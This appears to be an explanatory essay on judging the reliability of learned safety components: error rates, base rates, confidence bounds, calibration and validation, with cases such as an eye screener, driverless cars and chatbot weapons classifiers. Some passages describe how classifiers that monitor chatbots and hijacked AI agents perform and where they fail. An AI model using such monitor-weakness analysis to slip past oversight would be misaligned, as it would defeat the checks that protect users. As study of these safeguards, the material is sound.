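# Whether probabilistic AI safety components with confidence measures can be accepted as reliable

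## Probabilistic safety components and the meanings of confidence

A safety component is a part of a larger system meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, a railway interlock or the valve that opens before a boiler bursts. For most of engineering history, people built such parts to rules they could write down and inspect. A machine learning program instead adjusts itself to a large set of examples until its outputs mostly match the right answers. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet labelled photographs far more accurately than earlier methods had, and engineers have since used learned programs in medical imaging, cars and aircraft. Some of these programs now perform safety functions. Such a program is a *probabilistic safety component*. It makes errors at some rate, nobody can list those errors in advance, and it usually outputs a score rather than a definite answer. What would justify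 relying on one where its errors could kill people?

A pedestrian detector looks for people in a car's camera images and triggers the brakes. An eye-disease screener examines photographs of the retina and picks out the patients who should see a doctor. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts collision avoidance and diagnostic imaging among safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or damage the environment. Newer classifiers read conversations with a chatbot and block answers that would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic runs one on its model Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the classifier fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

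### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Each of these components can go wrong in two ways. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous cases that the component lets through, such as pedestrians it fails to detect, diseased eyes it passes as healthy, or weapons questions it allows. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A 1% false alarm rate means that the component flags 1% of harmless cases, but this rate alone doesn't determine what fraction of its alarms are false.

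The *operating threshold* is the score above which the component acts. Lowering it makes the car brake for more real pedestrians, but also for more shadows and plastic bags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) formalizes this for programs that monitor a chatbot's output as it appears. Its score measures safety rather than danger, so the alarm sounds when the score falls below the threshold, and raising the threshold can only increase the false alarm rate. The paper counts one false alarm if the score falls below the threshold at any step of a harmless answer. This choice matters because a long answer has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short one. The same detector can likewise have very different miss rates per camera frame and per pedestrian.

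Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, while improving the component can reduce both. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. Anthropic describes the new version as better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones (those that could serve either medicine or weapons), so the update did more than move the threshold. But the company gave no figure for missed harmful requests, saying only that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful content. Without knowing how the miss rate changed, an outsider can't tell how much of the drop in switches came from a better classifier and how much from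 a looser threshold.

### When the danger is rare

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 to a chatbot is dangerous, and that the classifier has a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Both sound respectable. Run 10 million requests through it:

| | Classifier fires | Classifier stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

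For each true alarm there are about 1,000 false ones. The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives in slightly different notation, is

precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where precision is the share of alarms that are true, p is the base rate (the share of all cases that are dangerous), m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. When p is tiny, almost everything depends on the ratio of p to f. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to zero would add a single true alarm to the 99 and leave the ratio at about 1,000. To get down to one false alarm for each true one, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, the same size as the base rate itself.

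Doctors know this problem well. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which applies the argument to predictions of violent crime, traces it to the statisticians Altman and Bland, who showed that even sensitive and specific tests do poorly when they screen for rare conditions. The problem may be less severe for an eye screener in a diabetes clinic. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 patient in 10 has the disease, and that the screener again misses 1% of sick patients and flags 1% of healthy ones. Out of every thousand patients, it flags 99 sick and 9 healthy, or 11 true alarms for each false one. That ratio is about ten thousand times better than in the previous example, with the same error rates.

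The chatbot example's 1% false alarm rate is probably too pessimistic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier set of classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's chatbot service and found that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.38%, the example would still produce about 380 false alarms for each true one. The base rate is much harder to estimate. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), "hundreds" of users worldwide had asked ChatGPT for help with bioweapons or poisons, mostly poisons. Pearl dates the requests to "last summer", while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they have been made since last summer. The count is a minimum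 because it includes only users whom somebody noticed. It suggests that the danger is rare, but the example's base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption.

Measurements on a related task show the same collapse at far higher base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that watch AI agents (language models that act through software tools) for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard measure called AUROC, which means it would rank a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random clean run about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacked, it still produced 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% were attacked, the calculated figure would be about 250.

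The same study found that precision depended as much on which harmless cases the detector processed as on how rare attacks were. Several detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones. A component's false alarm rate therefore depends on its *operational profile*, the distribution of situations it handles in real use. The same weapons classifier would raise more false alarms on a chatbot for microbiologists than on a homework helper, because microbiologists ask far more innocent questions about pathogens.

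The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If the car brakes hard for a shadow, the driver behind may hit it. A false alarm from an eye screener leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. If the first alarm only triggers a closer look, the system can tolerate many false ones. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate one that uses more. In the worked example, a second stage with the same two 1% rates would cut 1,000 false alarms per true one to about 10, provided that its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first stage. That is a strong assumption, because both classifiers may well flag the same harmless questions.

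### Three things called confidence

People who build probabilistic safety components, people who test them and people who approve them mean different things by "confidence".

To a builder, confidence usually means the *confidence score*, the probability the component assigns to its answer being right in a particular case. For example, a pedestrian detector might label a shape by the kerb as a person with a score of 0.97. In a typical neural network, this score comes from a final step called the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do. But softmax does not ensure that 97% of the shapes marked 0.97 are people. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, warns that such outputs may not indicate the actual probability of being correct,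 because training in practice often violates the conditions that the theory requires.

Testers use "confidence" to mean a *confidence bound*, a statistical limit on the component's true error rate, computed from a test sample. It describes the component's performance over many cases and does not give the chance of error in any particular case. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a program that screens AI-drafted plans for editing genomes refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. The true rate of wrongful refusals could still be above zero, but the result supports a 95% upper bound of 1.03%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no wrongful refusals in 288 independent cases would be below 5%.

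The bound depends heavily on the plans being independent, but 280 of the 288 came from one template and differed only in the name of the gene. *BioFirewall* discloses this and restricts its bound to that collection of plans rather than the requests that working scientists would send. The arithmetic is correct and the bound is narrow, but it gives little reason to expect few wrongful refusals in a real laboratory.

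That last judgement is a matter of *assurance confidence*, which is how strongly an assessor is justified in believing the whole safety argument. Engineers set out that argument in a *safety case*, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They break a main claim ("this car will not hit pedestrians more often than X") into smaller claims until each one can be supported by a test, an analysis or an inspection. A confidence bound may be part of the evidence for one of these smaller claims. The Fraunhofer paper makes the general point that a developer may measure a model's robustness with a known statistical interval and still be unable to show that the test samples were representative, or that the measured property has much to do with safety.

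The top-level claim of a safety case may itself contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with the confidence placed in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose record shows that such forecasts come true 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes trust in the forecaster and is not part of the forecast. A developer can therefore make a bold claim ("this system poses no cyber risk") with low confidence, or a modest claim ("the chance of damage above this amount is at most Z%") with high confidence.

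It is hard to be highly confident in a long argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which had seven parts that all had to be true. To have 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more parts. Barrett and colleagues add that high confidence might be easier to reach when a claim has several separate lines of support.

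A component can do well on one kind of confidence and badly on another. For example, a detector might give every answer a score of 0.99 but be right only 95% of the time. A large test will bound its error rate very close to 5%, so the bound is excellent, but the scores are too high and don't show which answers are wrong. Conversely, an eye screener might have accurate scores but have been tested on only 60 patients. Even if it made no errors on them, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be just under 5%. If the screener is then tested on 60,000 patients, all photographed with one clinic's camera, its scores and bound may both be sound for that clinic. They don't by themselves justify using it in a village with a different camera, because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations used for testing and those met in use.

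Some methods deliberately convert one kind of confidence into another. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a test in which a detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The method converts these counts into an opinion about a claim in the safety case, with 0.9558 belief, 0.0434 disbelief and 0.0008 uncertainty. The uncertainty is so small because the sample is large, so the method sensibly adds more by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the data. The conversion needs care because it treats the share of cones missed, about 4.3%, as the degree of disbelief in a claim about the detector. If the claim were "this detector finds at least 90% of cones", the same test would leave almost no statistical reason to disbelieve it.

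### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Confidence scores are usually expected to be *calibrated*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 90% of cases scored 0.9, for example, should turn out as predicted. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) starts from a broader definition, in which predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in that set. A hundred predictions of 0.6 are calibrated in this sense if 60 of the events occur, regardless of which 60.

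A component can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Suppose the weapons classifier ignores the text and gives every request a score of 0.00001. If 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous, that score exactly matches the observed frequency, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. But a question about homework gets the same score as a question about nerve gas, so no threshold can block one without blocking the other. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses the same construction as a counterexample and calls the result "perfectly-calibrated but useless". Plain accuracy fails in a similar way here, because a classifier that never flags a request is right 99.999% of the time.

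The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to give dangerous cases higher scores than harmless ones. A detector can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example if it ranks every pedestrian above every shadow but gives the pedestrians scores around 0.3. Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor discrimination, since developers can often correct the scores without retraining the component.

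Calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to 100 shapes in daylight, all of which are people, and to 100 shapes at night, of which 80 are people. The scores correctly predict 180 people among the 200 shapes, so they are calibrated overall, even though they are too low in daylight and too high at night. Höltgen shows that calibrated predictions correctly predict the total benefit or loss from a set of decisions if they are calibrated *within* each group of equally valuable or equally harmful outcomes. If a mistake at night does more harm, for example because the driver can't see the pedestrian either, the low scores in daylight no longer make up for the high scores at night.

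### Tolerable risk

How good a component has to be depends on how much risk society will accept. The National Academies take their terms from an international guide for writers of safety standards. *Safety risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. *Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level. A safe system therefore still carries some risk, and the threshold varies with context. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would, and a military aircraft may fly with risks that would keep the same aircraft out of commercial service. The National Academies add that people get hurt if society tolerates too much risk, and useful inventions stall if it tolerates too little.

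Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put rough numbers on the range. Both have long worked on the safety of critical computer systems. By assurance they mean the process of justifying a claim that failures will stay below some limit, and they grade it by the failure rate that it can support:

- weak assurance: about 1 in 1,000
- modest assurance: about 1 in a million
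- strong assurance: about 1 in a billion
- exceptional assurance: about 1 in a trillion, which they suggest for risks to human existence

They call these allocations speculative. The units also vary between fields (per hour, per mile, or per demand, meaning each time the system has to act), so the scale is only a guide to orders of magnitude.

Aviation is at the strict end of reliability requirements. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole service life of all aircraft of one type. That is 100 million to a billion flights, which works out to roughly one failure in a billion hours. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 3 in 10 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour, which is far more frequent than the aviation requirement allows. But matching human drivers may not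 be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who said that with about 3,200 road deaths a year in Germany, even 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. They conclude that the public might demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which is around the level required of aircraft.

On this scale, a learned component with a miss rate of 1% is ten times worse than weak assurance and ten million times worse than strong assurance. The cone detector's 4.3% is worse still. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a miss doesn't always lead to an accident. For a pedestrian to be injured, they have to step out, the detector has to miss them, the driver has to be looking elsewhere, and the car has to be moving fast enough to injure them. *Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates the probability of an accident from the probabilities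 of the failures and events that lead to it. Its core method is to multiply the probabilities along such a chain, allowing for failures and events that tend to occur together.

For the chatbot, the first two links are a dangerous request (1 in 100,000) and a miss (1 in 100), so one in every 10 million requests is dangerous and gets through. This rate falls between modest and strong on the scale, but a service that handled 100 million requests a day would still let through ten dangerous ones daily. Most of those might come from idle curiosity, but one might come from someone who intends harm. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby make the required rate depend on how many systems are in use, how heavily people use them and what kind of harm they can do.

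Learned components on their own therefore fall far short of what the most critical uses require, and there are four main views on how to deal with this. The first is to judge the component by its record, using enough representative tests or time in service to show that its error rate is below the tolerable level. The second is to let the component act alone only when its confidence score is high and has proved trustworthy, and to send other cases to a person or a safe default. Third, supporters of "guaranteed safe AI", a programme that Bloomfield and Rushby consider speculative, want to use an explicit model of the world to calculate the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, and to block the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. Fourth, Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the learned component as little as possible and place it behind *guards*, which are separate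 and preferably simpler components that check its output and can block it or force the system into a safe state.

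## The case for accepting a component on its measured record

The simplest reason to rely on a component is that it has worked in enough tests that resemble its real use. On this view, nobody needs to know how it reaches its answers. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. In medicine, it holds that a clinician is justified in using a black-box device's output if the device has passed the kind of safety and reliability evaluation that drugs and other devices go through. A *black box* is a program too complex for a person to follow from input to output, as most neural networks are. Holm contrasts the Validation View with the Explanation View, which requires that the clinician also receive an explanation of why the program gave that particular answer.

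### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London gave an influential version of the argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Evidence that patients got better justified the prescriptions.

London also argues that theories of mechanism have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. London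 would give careful measurement priority over explanation in medicine because it has much less causal knowledge than bridge engineering, where the physics is understood well enough to calculate whether a design will stand.

Insisting on explanation can also lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital can choose between an explainable screening tool that misses 15% of sick patients and an opaque one that misses 10%. Among 10,000 sick patients, the explainable tool misses 500 more. London thinks anyone who prefers the explainable tool has to show that it benefits patients enough to make up for those 500 missed cases.

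Current explanations of AI outputs may be of little use anyway. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust and transparency people expect in decisions about individual patients. A common method is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. According to Holm, the map shows which area mattered but not what in that area was important, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have noticed themselves. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease.

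Ghassemi and her co-authors instead want developers to validate a system on as many different populations as possible, show that it improves patients' health, and check that it doesn't disproportionately harm marginalised groups. Accuracy alone wouldn't meet this standard, because an eye screener could detect disease very reliably without saving anyone's sight if the patients it flagged never got an appointment.

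Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a philosophical argument for relying on a component's record. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees rain is justified in believing that it is raining, even if they know nothing about optics. Durán and Jongsma extend this idea to programs and call it computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a program's result if there is good evidence that the program is reliable. That evidence can include validation tests, checks that results hold up under small changes, the history of similar programs, and expert judgement. They accept that this justifies only the belief, such as that a patient probably has a disease, and doesn't settle what the doctor should do about it.

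Holm borrows an example in which an opaque program ranks treatments for breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell the patient how accurate the program is and what side effects to expect, but not why this treatment is likely to work better than the alternatives, so the two of them can't properly weigh the decision together. Holm limits his claim to decisions made jointly like this one. It applies less to an eye screener, which only decides who should see a specialist, and hardly at all to a pedestrian detector, which has to trigger the brakes before anyone could read an explanation.

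### When a record stops holding

A harder objection is that people who understand a component's mechanism can predict when its good record will stop holding. An engineer who knows that a detector depends on the contrast between a person and the road can predict trouble at dusk before any tests are run then, while someone who has only the record has to wait for results from those conditions.

The standard example is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that made their scores correct. Caruana's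 group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

London draws a different lesson from the same case. The network correctly predicted who was likely to die given standard care, and was wrong only when used to judge who needed care most. He proposes approving a component for the specific task on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, and discouraging other uses. Developers should also look for situations where the component becomes inaccurate, test it on several sets of data, and keep auditing it after release. Durán and Jongsma can add that their account has always counted expert knowledge and robustness checks as evidence alongside a score.

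This reply works for changes that somebody thought to test for. It works less well for the asthma case, because a hospital could sincerely describe its task as "predict the risk of death" and not notice that acting on the prediction would change the risk. Monitoring would eventually reveal the mistake through deaths, whereas a readable model let the researchers see it beforehand. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accordingly still defend explanation methods against their critics. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, though. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Ghassemi and London reject only the demand for an explanation as a condition of use.

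### How to validate a component

If acceptance rests on the measured record alone, much depends on how testers compile it. They fix the component, its operating threshold and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. If a developer instead tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best result, that result will be partly luck. The pass mark has to cover both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, because moving the threshold to lower one usually raises the other.

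The test cases should then come from the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, measure reliability as the probability that a component misclassifies an input drawn at random from real use. For a component that meets a few distinct situations, this is a weighted average:

overall error rate = (share of use in situation 1 × error rate in situation 1) + (share of use in situation 2 × error rate in situation 2) + …

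Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of people in daylight and 2% at night, and a tenth of the pedestrians it encounters are out at night. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. The same detector would have a miss rate of 0.1% in a test done entirely in daylight and 1.05% in a test split evenly between day and night.

Dong and colleagues also separate testing that assesses reliability from testing that looks for bugs. A tester looking for bugs deliberately picks strange and difficult cases, so the component's error rate on them is a poor estimate of its error rate in ordinary use. A random sample, however, may contain none of the strange cases. Developers need both kinds of test, but only random sampling from real use leads directly to a confidence bound. Dong and colleagues then combine the profile with evidence about how often small changes to an input alter the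 answer, because learned classifiers are known to be sensitive to such changes.

Testers also need to know the true answers, from a source that is independent of the component and preferably more accurate. If experts label eyes using the same photographs that the screener sees, they will label an eye as healthy when its disease doesn't show in the photograph, and the test will score the screener as correct for missing the disease too.

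After computing the bound, testers should compute it again with data from sites that had no part in development, because medical tools have failed after moving to new hospitals. The National Academies similarly say that safety cases in general succeed only if the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered.

The last step is monitoring after release, which is harder for misses than for false alarms. If an eye screener flags a healthy patient, the specialist who examines them finds the mistake. But nobody examines a sick patient whom the screener clears, so the miss may stay hidden until the patient starts to lose their sight. To measure the miss rate in use, a clinic would also have to send a random sample of cleared patients to a specialist.

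### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a component fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, testers look for the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

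p ≈ 3/n

To show that a component fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, traces it to the exact binomial limits that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 and to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

One failure doesn't ruin the argument, but it makes it more expensive. The testers now have to find the p at which the chance of *at most one* failure is 5%:

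(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is np ≈ 4.74, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,700 trials. The same method gives the other rows below.

| Failures observed | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

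Testers have to choose their row in advance. Suppose they plan 3,000 trials, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,700 trials in the hope of seeing no more. A component that really fails once in 1,000 trials would now pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance. If they repair the component after the failure, they must restart the count, because the repaired component is a new one. Tan notes that such guarantees hold only for the configuration that the developers tested.

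The independence requirement is just as strict. A thousand video frames of one woman crossing the road are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because a detector that misses her in the first frame will probably miss her in the next.

Developers can also measure the miss rate only on dangerous cases. If 1 chatbot request in 100,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, then finding 3,000 real ones means going through about 300 million requests and correctly labelling the dangerous ones. Developers are therefore likely to write dangerous requests themselves. That gives them enough trials, but these requests are not a random sample of what real attackers send, so the bound applies only to requests like the ones they wrote. For the most critical uses, testing would take impractically many trials even with an unlimited supply of dangerous cases, which is one reason some engineers prefer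 to rely on guards.

### The trial of an eye screener

The eye screener IDx-DR shows how the procedure works in practice. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the screener at ten primary care practices in the United States. The trial enrolled 900 people in 2017, all with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Existing staff at the practices photographed the participants' eyes after four hours of training, and none had done this before.

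IDx, which made the screener, paid for the trial, and the authors designed it with advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. To limit the conflict of interest, an outside contractor locked the program with its threshold already set and denied the company access to the program and the results until the data were final.

A specialist centre in Wisconsin provided the true answers. Three experienced readers there graded wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by certified photographers, and readers also examined scans of retinal thickness. None of them knew the screener's conclusions.

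Doctors describe a test by its *sensitivity*, which is 100% minus the miss rate, and its *specificity*, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate. The results for the 819 patients with complete data were:

| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

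The table contains two pass marks for each measure, which are easy to confuse. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded the 85% target for sensitivity, with a measured value of 87.2%. But the 95% confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial showed with that confidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. For specificity, the whole interval is above the target.

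The screener missed 25 of 198 patients with more than mild disease, or roughly 13%. On the scale of assurance in the previous section, that is more than a hundred times worse than "weak". A regulator might still accept it, for understandable reasons. Judged by the photographs, 38 patients had disease that threatened their sight, and the screener found 37 of them. A patient with milder disease whom it wrongly clears may be caught at the next screening, if they come back. The alternative was also often worse. Earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite found that eye specialists examining patients directly caught only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard. And fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

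The evidence about severe disease is limited because it comes from only 38 patients. The screener found 37 of them, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 86.2% to 99.9%. When Abràmoff and colleagues also counted patients whose swelling showed up only on the retinal scans, the screener found 47 of 51.

The main result excludes 33 patients whose images the screener rejected as not good enough, 10 of whom turned out to have more than mild disease. It also excludes another 40 patients who had no complete grading from Wisconsin. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the screener was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, so the lower bound was still slightly above 75%.

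An almost identical version of the screener had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, so the miss rate in the clinics was about four times higher. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely causes: the reference images were better and revealed disease the screener could not detect, the photographers were less experienced, and the patients were a less selective group. A regulator who had looked only at the laboratory result would have expected 6 misses among the 198 sick patients, but there were 25.

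The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument about mechanisms, because IDx-DR's workings were partly understood. It has separate detectors for particular signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and a further program combines their outputs. Abràmoff and colleagues expected this design to reduce racial bias, because the signs look the same in everyone, and they found no significant effect of race on accuracy. They also found more false alarms in patients under 65, and their knowledge of how the system works helped them suggest a reason. Younger retinas often have a shiny inner membrane that the system can mistake for fatty deposits.

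Based partly on these results, the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to give a result without a clinician reading the images. It was the first device in any field of medicine to receive that permission. The FDA placed it in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, because it judged that *special controls* would give reasonable assurance that such devices are safe and effective. These controls, set out in FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, include a requirement that the manufacturer describe the patients and the clinical environment in which it tested the device.

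The FDA has since focused more on changes to devices. Its final guidance of December 2024 allows a manufacturer to get future modifications authorised in advance, along with the tests that each modified version must pass. A draft guidance of January 2025 recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients and planning how to monitor it after release. The maker of IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) ran a new trial when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. The 2018 record couldn't simply carry over to the new camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that this camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina.

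### Counting crashes

Developers of driverless cars have to wait for fatal crashes to happen, whereas a clinic can recruit sick patients for a trial. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the rule of three to calculate how long developers would have to wait. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

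That is the least driving such a demonstration could require. The same hundred cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to estimate the death rate to within 20% of its true value. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone, and need other methods as well.

Companies can instead release driverless taxis gradually and compare their crashes with those of human drivers. A peer-reviewed study published in 2025 by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs such a service, covered 56.7 million miles travelled without a human driver up to January 2025. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%), and crashes at intersections that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Crashes with suspected serious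 injuries or deaths were also significantly less frequent overall.

These intervals leave little doubt that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, but how reassuring that is depends on the benchmark. Kusano and colleagues adjusted the human crash rates to match the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated. The benchmark still includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It is therefore the right comparison for predicting what happens if Waymo's cars replace average drivers, but a passenger deciding whether to switch from a sober and careful driver needs a stricter one. Kusano and colleagues also work for Waymo, although they took the crashes from reports that federal regulators require.

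The study is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national average, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have more than an even chance of killing nobody over that distance. Waymo has driven many more miles since, and fatality comparisons become more informative as the total grows. But the company keeps changing its software, and adding up miles across versions assumes that no update has made the cars more dangerous in some rare situation. The crash record also reflects the whole car, including its several kinds of sensor and its cautious driving style, so it can't show how often the pedestrian detector alone misses someone, or how the same detector would perform in another manufacturer's car.

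## The case for accepting a component that reports when it is unsure

A single error rate averages over easy and difficult cases, but a component's errors usually cluster in the difficult ones, such as a blurred photograph of a retina or a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. If those cases also get low confidence scores, the component can leave them to a person or a safe fallback and act alone on the rest. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians might then be acceptable if nearly all of its misses come with a low score and the car slows down whenever the score is low.

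*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of how confidence scores can be used. If a car's detection network can't confidently tell whether the road ahead is clear, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. If a diagnostic network has low confidence, a doctor should take over. Both uses depend on the score matching how likely the network is to be right, and Guo and colleagues found that the scores of the most accurate networks of the time often didn't match this likelihood.

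### How to measure calibration

A component is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, answers with that score have probability p of being right. No finite test can check this directly, because hardly any two cases get the same score. Testers therefore sort the cases into bins, such as scores from 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right. A *reliability diagram* plots the share of right answers against the average score. The points of a calibrated component lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it.

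The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share right − average score|

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers fall in the top bin, with an average score of 0.96, and 90% of them are right. The other 400 fall in a lower bin, with an average score of 0.85, and 70% of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.096. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.15 here). They suggest it for high-risk uses, where a large gap in a small bin matters even if it barely changes the average.

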